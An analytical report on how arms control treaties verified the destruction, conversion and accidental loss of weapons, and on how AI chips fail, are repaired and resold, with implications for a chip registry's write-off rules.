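These visits also came out of a shared quota. New START allowed eight "Type Two" inspections a year, which also had to cover storage depots, repair sites, test ranges and former bases, so each visit to look at cut-up missiles left one fewer for checking a depot for undeclared ones. CFE avoided this trade-off. Its *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) set each state's quota of ordinary inspections during the three-year reduction period at 10 percent of its declared units and sites a year, and visits to watch reductions did not count towards it. A state with 300 units and sites therefore had to accept 30 ordinary inspections a year, however many teams also came to see its tanks destroyed.

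Under START, satellites were enough to confirm that a missile silo had been destroyed. The owner gave 30 days' notice and moved all missiles and support equipment at least a kilometre away, so that analysts would have less clutter to interpret. Once the owner opened the silo door, it had 180 days to remove the door and either dig out the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blast it to at least six. Until this was done, the silo counted as if it held a deployed missile. Afterwards the owner had to leave the hole open to view for 90 days before filling it with earth.

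This method required no inspection visits, though the owner had to keep a large hole safe for months. It worked because a silo cannot move. Its coordinates identify it, so the owner cannot substitute another, and a replacement would require construction that satellites could probably see. Neither safeguard applies to a mobile missile, and from above its crushed casing looks much like that of any other missile of the same type.

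Even for silos, an image of the hole did not show what had happened to the missile inside. START did not require the owner to destroy that missile. The owner could keep it as a non-deployed missile, and if the owner chose to eliminate it, the treaty set no procedure and required only a notification. New START later relaxed the rules for mobile missiles and bombers, but it gave the other side a right to visit destroyed silos.

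Under START, cutting up a bomber took too long for inspectors to watch, but satellites could follow the work once someone had confirmed the type of aircraft. For bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, inspectors could check the type before cutting began. Most of these bombers counted as ten warheads each on the American side and eight on the Soviet side. Without the check, a state could have cut up a bomber that counted as one warhead, or none, and claimed credit for eight or ten.

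### How Soviet crews reversed a cut

A signed report shows that an item was in pieces on a certain day, but the owner may be able to put some of the pieces back together. This happened under the INF Treaty with the launcher vehicles for the SS-23, a short-range Soviet missile.

The INF Treaty treated American and Soviet launchers differently. The United States had to cut the chassis of each Pershing launcher in two. The Soviet Union had to remove the missile-raising mechanism and its mountings from each SS-23 launcher, along with the launcher's levelling supports, and then cut off at least 0.85 metres of the body behind the rear axle. The rest could still be used as a heavy vehicle. START's analysis records that the Soviets afterwards welded sections back onto some of these vehicles.

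Welding a vehicle back to its full length did not alone produce a working launcher, because the raising mechanism was already in pieces. The crews may only have wanted a more useful truck, and the INF Treaty's elimination protocol did not explicitly forbid the repair. But the shortened body was a lasting, visible sign that a vehicle had gone through elimination. Restoring the length would have made it harder for an inspector or satellite analyst to tell the vehicle from a launcher that had never been cut.

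START's negotiators responded with a more exact rule. The owner of a road-mobile launcher had to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis and then cut that piece in two, which INF had not required. Nobody was allowed to attach anything afterwards that made the chassis longer. The Soviet side still wanted to use the vehicles in the civilian economy, and START allowed this as long as the use was consistent with the treaty. It did not allow this for railcars that had carried missiles, which their owners had to cut in half.

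The ban on reattachment was harder to verify than the original cut. Inspectors saw the vehicle being shortened, but it could then leave for a mine or a building site, and START's elimination procedures did not provide for a later check on each vehicle. New START required eliminated launchers at declared facilities to look different from deployed ones, with a paint scheme that satellites could distinguish, but this did not help with vehicles kept elsewhere. The other side has to keep track of the remains for longer when they are more useful. A crushed motor case needs no such rules, because it has no further use as a motor or as anything else.

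START's submarine rules dealt with the same risk by extending the display period. One way to eliminate a submarine was to cut out its missile tubes and the surrounding hull. The submarine then had to stay visible for at least ten days after the owner reported that the work was complete. The analysis says this was partly to stop the owner from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment or starting to rebuild it before observation ended.

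### Display and conversion

Static display and conversion leave an almost complete object behind, so the treaties relied mostly on limiting how many were allowed. INF set a cap of 15 for each kind of item, required the owner to remove the propellant and disable the launchers, and gave the other side 60 days to inspect. START also limited the number of displays and gave the other side 30 days to inspect, but it did not specify how to make an item "inoperable and unusable".

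The CFE Treaty let a state display up to 1 percent of its ceiling in each category, or eight items if that was more. The state had to ruin the fuel tanks of each displayed item, and either remove the engine and damage its mountings or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. Each state could also keep two working items of every existing type for museums.

CFE's conversion allowance was much larger. Besides tanks, a state could convert armoured combat vehicles equal to 15 percent of its ceiling, up to 3,000, and small states could convert at least 150 of each. A state with a ceiling of 13,160 tanks, as in the earlier accident cap example, could have displayed 131 tanks and converted 750, together about 13 percent of the 6,840 it had to reduce. To convert a vehicle, the state still had to cut the gun and remove much of the hull's top armour. If it abandoned the conversion after making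 those cuts, it had to destroy the vehicle.

START and New START also allowed a country to convert a weapon, for example by modifying a nuclear bomber to carry only conventional weapons. Under START, the converted aircraft could not fly until it had gone to a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it. New START extended this to 30 days and required the country to exhibit the first conversion of each type. But a converted weapon stays in service, so the other side has to trust that the change is permanent. The parties later disagreed about whether some converted launchers could be changed back.

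## How the rules worked in practice, from crashed bombers to decaying tanks

The parties to START agreed to keep accident reports secret, so most of what the public knows about lost and wrecked weapons comes from air force press offices, independent researchers and the totals that governments released twice a year. These sources cover American bombers best, because a bomber crash is hard to hide.

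### American bombers, 2008 to 2016

The United States lost one B-2 and three B-52s to accidents in nine years, two of the four under START and two under New START. The dates for the B-52s come from the Nautilus Institute's *B-52H Fleet Structure and New START Treaty-related Armament Capability Changes, 2008-2024* (2024), which tracks the fleet by serial number.

| Aircraft | Accident | Treaty | Replacement |
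|---|---|---|---|
| **B-2** | Crashed at Guam, 23 February 2008 | START | None |
| **B-52H 60-0053** | Crashed off Guam, 21 July 2008 | START | None |
| **B-52H 60-0049** | Burned at Barksdale, Louisiana, 28 January 2014 | New START | 61-0007, "Ghost Rider", in service from September 2016 |
| **B-52H 60-0047** | Burned during take-off at Guam, 19 May 2016 | New START | 60-0034, "Wise Guy", in service from March 2021 |

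The B-2 was about to fly home from Andersen Air Force Base when it crashed. Both pilots ejected, and Air Combat Command reported the crash two days later in *B-2 crashes at Andersen* (2008). Under START, the United States had until 28 February to notify Russia. No copy of that notification appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States classified the aircraft as an accidental loss or as disabled beyond repair. Only the second label would have required the United States to destroy the remains by the treaty's procedures.

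The published totals fit both crashes of 2008. *START Anew* (Kimball, 2008) reproduced the treaty data for 1 January 2008, which included 20 B-2s and 95 B-52s equipped for nuclear cruise missiles. A year later, the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) listed 19 and 94. The tables don't include reasons for the changes, but the crashes are the obvious explanation. The American total of missiles and bombers fell by 27 over the same year, from 1,225 to 1,198. The other 25 removed from the count were B-1 bombers, so the two lost aircraft could not have been identified from the total alone.

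These write-offs were of little use to the United States. START allowed 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the United States was already 375 below that limit. It was closer to the limit of 6,000 warheads, with 5,914 at the start of 2008, which left room for 86. The B-2 counted as one warhead and a B-52 equipped for cruise missiles as ten, so the two crashes made room for 11 more.

New START counted 20 B-2 bombers, but an early fact sheet on the treaty seemed to list 22. Northrop Grumman had built only 21, and one had crashed. Air Staff officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the sheet listed two test aircraft twice, once on their own line and once among the nine "non-deployed" bombers.

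#### The bomber that burned at Barksdale

The 2014 case is the most informative because the owner kept the wreck for years. An electrical fire broke out during routine maintenance, according to The War Zone's *A B-52H Nicknamed Wise Guy Becomes the Second to Ever Come Back*. The Air Force and Boeing then studied the damage and estimated repair costs. Woodruff reports in *Gearing up for a 'Ghost' ride* that they recommended retiring the aircraft and bringing back a stored B-52 from the "Boneyard" at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, because that was cheaper.

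"Beyond repair" therefore depended partly on what else the Air Force could buy with the money. The Air Force might have repaired the same damage if the Boneyard had been empty. New START's definition allowed this kind of reasoning.

The burnt aircraft was still at Barksdale in February 2017, when Bright photographed a mechanic preparing it for towing (*Aircraft 0049 retires from service*, 2017). According to the Nautilus Institute, the Air Force moved it to Davis-Monthan that July and dismantled it in 2018. Under START's rule for disabled items, it would have counted for the four years until then. Under New START, the United States had to report the damage by 2 February 2014 and could then stop counting the aircraft. Neither Woodruff nor the Nautilus Institute gives the date it did so.

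New START was stricter about old, undamaged bombers. Retired B-52Gs at Davis-Monthan still counted under the treaty until the Air Force cut them up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Last B-52G Falls to New START*. The Air Force eliminated 39 of them. The last one had to stay in place for 60 days so that Russian satellites could confirm its destruction, according to a photograph caption by Ruiz (2013) in *The final elimination of a B-52G*. The aircraft at Barksdale had flown far more recently than any of these, yet the treaty did not require anyone to cut it up.

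The fire also allowed the Air Force to add another nuclear bomber in place of the one it had lost. Ghost Rider left storage in February 2015, and mechanics fitted it with modified equipment salvaged from the wreck. It returned to service as a nuclear-capable aircraft, while the Air Force converted the 12 B-52Hs still in storage to carry only conventional weapons. By March 2017 the United States had reached its planned force of 66 nuclear bombers, with 20 B-2s and 46 B-52s (Kristensen, 2017, *New START Data Shows US Implementation, Questions About Bomber Force*). Ghost Rider was presumably one of the 46. If the United States had faked the fire and hidden the aircraft it reported as burned, it would have had 47 nuclear B-52s while declaring 46.

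#### The 2016 crash and its replacement

A B-52 crash on Guam in May 2016 left the Air Force with 75 of the bombers, one fewer than Congress required, according to *After a decade in the "Boneyard," Wise Guy back in action* (Moore, 2021). The Air Force replaced the aircraft to meet that requirement. New START set no separate number for B-52s.

Wise Guy had been in storage since August 2008. The treaty listed the Boneyard as both a storage site and a site for converting or eliminating bombers, and the Air Force had to move the aircraft from one to the other before restoring it, according to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base's *"Wise Guy" Rises Again* (2019). The aircraft returned equipped for conventional weapons only, so it did not count toward the treaty's limits.

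No notification of this crash appears to be public either. The American total of deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers fell from 878 in March 2016 to 848 in September, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016), a research site run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. The crashed bomber accounts for at most one of the 30.

Researchers could track the B-52s because none has been built since 1962. The Nautilus Institute's list accounts for 102 aircraft in every year from 2014 to 2024. In 2024, 76 were in service, 11 were in storage, four were used for ground training, one was used as a model for fitting new equipment, and ten had been destroyed. If a working B-52 reappeared after its owner had reported it destroyed, its serial number would match one of the ten listed as destroyed.

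### START's asterisk for broken missiles

START's original accident rules covered mobile ICBMs but no other missiles. In March 2002 the parties filled this gap at the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission with coordinated statements, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002). If a silo-based ICBM or a submarine missile was beyond repair, its owner could send a notification describing the circumstances. The missile still counted until the owner eliminated it. Until then, the owner would mark the number of missiles in the database with an asterisk and give the broken missile's location in a footnote.

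This arrangement treated whether a missile worked and whether it counted as separate questions, which New START later merged. The other side knew that a missile at a base was broken and where to look for it. The owner could explain why a missile was out of use without getting anything in return. The arrangement was probably easy to accept because START did not limit the number of these missiles outside their launchers. Under a tight ceiling, it might have been harder to agree on, because a broken missile would have taken the place of a working one.

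The parties also adjusted procedures as problems arose. In 1999 Ukraine wanted to clear the remains of scrapped bombers sooner than the treaty's display period allowed. The United States said it planned to inspect them in batches of at least five, within 14 days of hearing that the fifth was ready. Ukraine could then move the remains immediately.

### Conversions that Russia could not confirm

The largest public dispute over proof was about converted weapons rather than lost or wrecked ones. In February 2018 Russia complained that the United States had met New START's limits partly by converting weapons in ways that Russia could not confirm. The complaint covered 56 launch tubes on Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The Nautilus Institute also lists 41 converted bombers, 29 in service and 12 in storage. One of the 12 in storage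 at the time was Wise Guy, which later replaced the bomber wrecked on Guam. By Russia's reasoning, Wise Guy should still have counted toward the limits.

The US Navy converted the submarines by disabling four tubes on each of 14 boats. As Podvig understood it, the Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the covers shut. Crews could reverse both steps. He reports that the United States held that New START did not require conversions to be permanent and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled.

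New START required that the other party be able to "confirm" a conversion. If the procedure was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince anyone. Podvig first thought Russia probably had a good case, and he suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. A reader then pointed him to the protocol's list of permitted procedures, which included removing the gas generator. He concluded that Russia's argument was weaker than he had thought, though not baseless.

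Russia also objected to four "training silos" at American missile bases. The United States had declared them under START but left them out under New START, whose definition covered only "full-scale" training launchers. The United States argued that these silos could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, but he thought the United States should show Russia why the silos no longer qualified.

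The disputed items totaled 101, about an eighth of the 800 launchers and bombers that New START allowed. By comparison, the two New START accidents involved one aircraft each. The governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement but never issued it. They still extended the treaty in 2021.

The American argument held only while Russia could inspect the tubes, because a reversible change needs repeated checks. Russia's right to make those checks ended with the treaty in February 2026. Destroying the tubes would have cost more, but Russia would not have needed to keep checking them.

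### Losses after the notifications stopped

On 28 February 2023 Russia stopped all New START notifications, including those about eliminations and conversions, according to the U.S. government's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*. The United States stopped updating its data on 1 March and began withholding notifications on 1 June. It called these steps lawful countermeasures. Russia had been refusing American inspections since 2022.

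Two later events show what the other side could still learn from satellite images. In September 2024, images showed the wreck of a silo that Russia had used to test its new Sarmat missile. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers at their airfields, and satellites recorded the damage. A drone strike is not an accident, but a burnt-out bomber of a type covered by New START would probably have qualified as disabled beyond repair. Russia would have had five days to send the bomber's location and identifier.

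A ruined silo is easy to identify from above, but a damaged bomber is harder to assess. An image may show a broken wing or a scorched fuselage, but not the aircraft's identifier or whether its owner intends to repair it. Without a notification, analysts have to wait and see whether the aircraft moves.

War can also reverse the usual incentive to lie about losses. In peacetime, a country could falsely report a weapon as lost to make room for another under a treaty limit. A government under attack may instead want to hide real losses from its enemy and its own public, even if that leaves its declared total too high.

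The American government still had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but it thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number for part of the year. A few false loss claims would also be a small violation, and small violations are the hardest to detect without notifications and inspections.

### Tanks lost in war

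CFE's accident clause could not easily handle losses from the fighting in the Caucasus. Armenia and Azerbaijan had each captured and lost equipment in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, explains that the other parties could not estimate the amounts, and could not verify them on site because the area was too dangerous for inspectors.

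A tank lost in the fighting might have been destroyed, captured by enemy troops, or taken by a force outside any government's control, in which case nobody may have declared it. In all three cases its former owner would report one tank fewer. Other governments could not tell which had happened without visiting the battlefield or getting an honest count from everyone who had fought there. When the reduction period ended in November 1995, Armenia was slightly above its ceilings and Azerbaijan was further above its own.

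The war in Chechnya led to a dispute over the weapons Russia had kept. CFE set extra limits for the "flank" zone, which included Russia's part of the Caucasus, and allowed Russia only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units there. Russia listed several hundred weapons, most in this zone, as awaiting removal from the treaty area, although CFE had no such category. Russia also left out the equipment of its marines and coast guard. Wallner writes that Russia "prettified" its figures for the zone by almost 50 percent. In 1996 the parties settled the dispute by making the zone smaller.

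These disputed figures were exceptions. By the end of the reduction period, CFE's parties had carried out 2,351 inspections, and most of the data they had exchanged proved accurate. They had reduced their forces by 47,424 weapons, 95 percent of what the treaty required. *Strengthening Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Watson, 2020) notes that reductions later passed 70,000 weapons and that there were more than 5,000 inspections.

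### What destruction cost, and the tanks left to rust

CFE's destruction methods were expensive. Germany had inherited the East German army's weapons and had the second-largest reduction liability, after Russia's. Wallner puts the cost of Germany's reductions at more than 100 million German marks. Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling weapons or giving them to NATO allies, so the total does not show how much it cost to destroy each weapon.

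Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, saying that it could not afford them and would rather sell its surplus tanks. It resumed in October, after Germany promised support and the first technical help arrived. Wallner points out that the high cost of destruction encouraged states to export their weapons, which also removed them from the owner's count but left them in working order.

The hardest case was the equipment that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, before it signed CFE. In a separate political declaration, it promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of these weapons by the end of 1995. Russia inherited the promise and fulfilled about a third of it. By autumn 1995 it had destroyed or converted only 2,500 of the 8,000 tanks and armoured combat vehicles covered, and it cited costs of about 30 million marks. If that sum was for the remaining 5,500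 vehicles, it came to roughly 5,500 marks each.

In May 1996 the parties accepted a cheaper method. Russia could leave equipment outdoors with the hoods raised so that the weather would ruin it. Russia promised to finish the whole task by 2000. If it still could not meet the target despite good intentions, its finances could be taken into account under a substitution rule.

Wallner says that the other parties accepted decay only "under certain conditions", but he does not list the conditions or describe the evidence that Russia had to provide. Decay is hard to document because a tank rusts gradually, whereas an inspector can sign a report on the day a gun barrel is cut. Rain will probably ruin a tank's engine and wiring long before it damages the armour or the gun, which were the parts that CFE's cutting rules were meant to destroy, so an army with enough money could perhaps restore a tank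 after a few winters outside.

The method did have some advantages for the other side. Rows of vehicles with their hoods up are probably visible to satellites, and analysts could check each year whether anyone had moved or covered them. Restoring thousands of old tanks would also have been expensive for a government that said it could not afford to scrap them. And these weapons were already outside the area the treaty limited, so a few restored tanks would have mattered less there than in Germany or Poland.

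### Whether anyone made a false loss claim

None of these cases involved a proven false loss claim, but that is weak evidence that nobody made one, partly because a successful false claim looks like a true one. START's accident notifications were also secret, and governments do not publish everything they suspect. For example, the American report on New START has a classified annex on Russia's compliance. If one government doubted another's account of a fire, it might have raised the matter privately, without any public record.

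There are also too few cases to support a general conclusion. If one loss claim in five were false, four claims chosen at random would still all be true about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The four American bombers were not a random sample, either. The Air Force discussed them publicly, and the B-2 and the bomber lost in 2016 had crews who survived to describe what happened. It would be much easier to lie about a missile that burned in a closed shelter.

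The documented disputes were mostly about how weapons were classified. Russia put tanks in a category that the CFE treaty did not have, and the United States stopped declaring its training silos. A government that reclassifies a weapon can defend its reading of the treaty if someone objects, but it has no such defence if an inspector finds a missile it had reported as burned.

### What deterred cheating

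The accident clauses alone could deter only some cheating. New START required only a notification. INF's site visits and CFE's cap were stronger, but the visits didn't cover losses at sea and the cap didn't apply after the reduction period.

The rarity of accidents probably mattered more. The United States lost four B-2 and B-52 bombers in total over nine years. At that rate, hiding 20 bombers behind false accident reports would take 45 years. Reporting them all in one year would make the other side suspicious even if it never examined a wreck. Planned removals were far more common. In 2024, the United States removed six Minuteman missiles and the first stages of eight Trident missiles from the count, nine by test firing and five through elimination procedures.

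A hidden bomber would also have been hard to use, because it needs a long runway, a trained crew and regular maintenance, and satellites can photograph it whenever it is outside. Because production had ended, researchers could account for all 102 B-52Hs. A mobile missile is easier to hide, which helps explain START's stricter rules for it. AI chips would be even easier to hide because they are small, and they would be harder to count than bombers because factories are still making them.

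Inspections elsewhere added some risk that a cheat would be caught. According to the American report, the chance of detection during inspections can deter false declarations. That argument was about warhead numbers, but the same reasoning applies to a missile that an inspector might come across at a depot. Inspectors did notice small discrepancies. By 1995 Russian inspectors had seen an inert model of a Poseidon missile at a Navy museum in Washington, where it had been on display since 1980. The United States had accidentally left it off START's list.

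The years after 2022, when inspections and notifications had both stopped, were a rough test of how much they contributed. The United States still saw no large-scale violation in 2024. Satellites and other intelligence may have been enough to detect one, or Russia may not have wanted to commit one, having said publicly that it would keep to the limits. But the American government could no longer be sure that Russia was not exceeding the limits by a few weapons.

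## How AI chips fail and what happens to the broken ones now

AI chips are too numerous for researchers to follow each loss by serial number, as they could with American bombers, which rarely crashed. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier, shipped more than three million chips to data centres in 2023. If one in a hundred of those chips failed permanently each year, their owners would have about 30,000 losses a year to report.

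Many of the failures that operators record end with a restart, and the chip returns to service. Anyone drafting a write-off rule needs to know how many chips never return to service, and that number is much harder to find.

### What operators mean by a broken chip

Most AI chips in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). The manufacturer puts the processor and several stacks of memory into one sealed package, then mounts the package on a board with its power circuits. A server often holds eight of these units, connected by fast links, along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. A fault in any of these parts can stop the work, and different faults can look alike at first because the operator sees only a crashed or frozen program.

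Nvidia's driver reports many faults as numbered codes that indicate a remedy. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) lists the codes from a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs managed with Lablup's software. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults on Delta, a system of 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois.

| Fault | Usual remedy | What happens to the GPU |
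|---|---|---|
| **Memory error that the GPU contains** | Restart the program | Stays in service |
| **Error on a link between GPUs** | Reset the GPU or reboot the server | Usually stays in service |
| **GPU stops responding to its server** | Reboot the server | Stays in service if the reboot works |
| **GPU runs out of spare memory rows** | Replace the GPU | Leaves the server |
| **Network card, power supply or cooling fault** | Repair or replace that part | Usually unharmed |

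A technician can swap a network card or a power supply in the data centre. A specialist workshop can probably replace power components on the GPU's own board. Faults in the processor or a memory stack are the most serious, because both are inside the sealed package.

Memory faults offer the closest thing to an objective test of when a GPU is finished. Each bank of memory has spare rows, and the GPU substitutes one when a row develops an uncorrectable error. After eight substitutions in one bank, the GPU raises a flag indicating that it should be replaced, according to Lablup. Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly log errors showing that they have run out of spare rows. But this threshold is for reliability, and a GPU that has reached it may still be able to calculate. An owner with few alternatives might keep using it.

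The one GPU replacement that Lablup describes in detail did not follow this pattern. The GPU corrected memory errors for about 55 days and used up 254 spare rows, most of them after a sudden rise in late October. It never reported a fault code. Then its server stopped recognising it, and the operators replaced it on 17 November 2025. Nvidia tells operators they can ignore the kind of errors the GPU had been correcting.

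The term "fatal failure" can mislead outsiders. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, defines it as one that requires resetting, repairing or replacing the hardware before anyone can use it again. A GPU with a fatal failure may therefore be running again within an hour. If a chip registry accepted the operator's label as proof that a chip was permanently broken, it would remove many working chips from its records.

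#### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running but occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can expose weak hardware that would probably have passed the factory's stress tests. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

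These faults are slow to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers on a later training job at Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and that each investigation took between several hours and several days. An owner might reasonably retire a chip with such a fault, but an inspector who switched it on would probably see it working normally. A dishonest owner could therefore claim that a healthy chip had the same fault, and a short test would not show whether the claim was true.

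A chip may also be too slow for one job and good enough for another. When 60 servers train a model together, all of them wait for the slowest. Operators of the Lablup cluster therefore kept certain servers out of the large job, often by giving them small jobs instead. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. At least some of their GPUs were still usable, so an owner who wrote off every chip unfit for large-scale training would write off useful ones.

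### How often chips fail for good

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246. At that rate, a fleet would have about ten GPU-related interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

Meta was counting the times its training job stopped, though people sometimes read that figure as the rate at which GPUs fail permanently. One bad GPU could stop the job more than once before anyone removed it, and a GPU that stopped the job once might have needed only a reset.

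Salpekar and colleagues give later figures from Meta for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about ten interruptions a year per 100 GPUs from all causes, compared with about 17 for Llama 3. Faults in the GPU's processor used to be the leading cause, but Meta reduced them to 7.4 percent of interruptions by fixing specific failure modes and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory in the GPU package became the leading cause, at 22.9 percent.

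The table's entries for the GPU's processor, memory and temperature hardware add up to 214 of 678 interruptions, or a little over three a year per 100 GPUs. This is probably an undercount, because some of the 122 interruptions listed under "PCIe device" also came from GPUs. The same paper gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which works out to about 29 a year per 100 GPUs. That is nearly three times the rate of interruptions from all causes in the smaller job, so the rate varies even within one company's figures.

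In a smaller study, Lablup recorded 17 failure events among its 504 GPUs in 55 days, including slow servers and unreachable machines. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a model Nvidia released in 2018, and logged every incident for a year. Of the 58 incidents, 50 ended with a reset and eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

| Fleet | Period | Interruptions or incidents | Per 100 GPUs a year | GPUs known to have been replaced |
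|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3: up to 16,384 H100s** | 54 days | 419 | 17 | Not stated |
| **Salpekar and colleagues: about 32,000 GPUs** | Not stated | 678 | 10 | Not stated |
| **Lablup: 504 B200s** | 55 days | 17 | 22 | At least 1 |
| **Cao and colleagues: 128 V100s** | 1 year | 58 | 45 | 1 |

Cao and colleagues report an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent, which is eight failures divided by 128 GPUs. Only one of the eight failed devices was a GPU, so the rate relevant to write-offs is 0.8 percent. If Lablup's cluster had only the one replacement, its annual rate would be about 1.3 percent.

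A permanent failure rate of around one percent a year is therefore plausible, but the evidence is thin. A single failure among 128 GPUs is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 4 percent. For the Lablup cluster, the upper end would be about 7 percent. The V100s were also unusual because Cao and colleagues had tested them under load and discarded the weak ones before they started counting failures.

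Other published rates are higher but harder to interpret. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, which is very unlikely to be the share of GPUs that fail permanently. The figure may include every kind of part, or count a whole server as failed when one component fails.

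Recovery statistics do not show how many GPUs stay broken, because software can resolve a failure by moving the work to a healthy server without fixing the broken GPU. *Leto* cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent on 256 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the system automatically resolved 89 of 99 failures in one large deployment.

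Failure rates also differ between chip generations. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, measured by the average time between errors. But in Meta's later job, memory was the leading cause of interruptions. Newer chips have more memory, which may be part of the reason. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s with 40 gigabytes. A regulator who based an allowance on one generation's failure rate would need to revise it for the next.

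### Where a failed unit goes

When a fault occurs during training, the operator often starts by taking the whole server out of service, because the training software has to work around the fault within minutes. Meta's software removes some faulty servers automatically. Seven of the eight GPUs inside may still work, and nobody knows whether any chip is dead until someone examines the server.

The company that notices the fault may not own the hardware. In the Beam deployment, most of the server failures in one group came from power faults, which the cloud provider fixed. Five organisations ran the Lablup cluster, including a telecoms company, a model developer and Nvidia. A reporting rule would have to make one of them responsible, because otherwise each could assume another had filed the report.

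After diagnosis, a unit can take one of several routes, changing holders along the way. The records in this table are the ones ordinary business practice would likely produce.

| Stage | Who holds the unit | Record likely to exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | Operator or cloud provider | Fault codes, monitoring data, repair ticket |
| **Warranty return** | Server maker or chip maker | Return form, serial numbers of the old and new units |
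| **Refurbishment** | Manufacturer or its contractor | Test results, perhaps a new label |
| **Parts recovery** | Repair firm or recycler | Often only an inventory of parts |
| **Resale** | Dealer, then a new owner | Invoice |
| **Scrapping** | Recycler | Certificate, often by weight or batch |

These records are private, and nothing automatically links one company's records to the next company's. The records become harder to link as a unit loses value, because companies gain less from tracking it. A manufacturer that sends out a free replacement has a strong reason to check the serial number of the unit it gets back, but a recycler buying a pallet of old boards has little reason to list each chip.

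For a chip registry, a warranty return is a change of holder, much as a missile removed for maintenance stayed in New START's database as non-deployed. The return is easily mistaken for a loss because the operator's books show one GPU gone and another in its place. The old unit is in the manufacturer's warehouse, and if the manufacturer repairs it, it may go to a different customer. Removing the chip from the registry when it is returned would leave a repairable unit that nobody was tracking.

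Replacing hardware can disrupt records tied to particular units, as happened on the Lablup cluster. After one replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the affected servers could not rejoin the pool. Automatic restarts of the training job failed for hours because it needed 60 servers at once. The operators then switched to floating licences, which are not tied to one machine. This was a sensible fix for them, but it weakened the link between a licence and a physical unit. Operators would also press for looser rules if a registry stopped work whenever someone swapped a part.

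Chips that still work also leave data centres in large numbers. Cao and colleagues say owners usually use a chip for about three years, roughly the length of the warranty, then sell it to make room for newer models. A V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026. The price of a 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900 by then.

Old chips can still do useful work in groups. On one test with a small language model, the 128 V100s produced about 224,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, compared with about 63,000 for a single new B200. With a larger model, they produced only about 1,500 tokens a second, compared with 37,000 for a server with eight B200s. The V100s also used far more electricity per token. Even so, a low price or a retirement notice is poor evidence that a chip no longer matters.

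Cao and colleagues point out that second-hand chips come with uncertain histories. A buyer cannot easily tell whether an earlier owner retired a chip because it was old, because it gave wrong results, or because it had failed and somebody had repaired it.

### The repair trade in restricted chips in China

The clearest evidence that repairers can return broken AI chips to service comes from China. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, before the chip had launched. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms there offering to repair H100s, A100s and other Nvidia chips (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

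Owners of restricted Nvidia chips in China have no warranty to use. Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* explains that Nvidia cannot support these chips there, and that years of heavy use have caused more of them to fail. Local workshops have taken over the repairs that Nvidia handles elsewhere.

The Decoder, citing the Reuters report, describes two repair firms. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. It handles up to 500 Nvidia chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers to imitate a data centre. The other, which used to rent out GPUs, repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of a chip's original price. At those maximum rates, the two firms could handle 8,400 chips a year.

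These figures came from the repair firms, which may want to look busy. They do not show how many chips worked afterwards, or how many had a dead processor rather than a faulty fan or power component. The reports also do not describe anyone declaring a chip destroyed to a regulator and then sending it for repair. They do show that workshops can build a business on fixing advanced GPUs without the manufacturer's help, so a manufacturer's refusal to repair a chip does not prove that nobody can.

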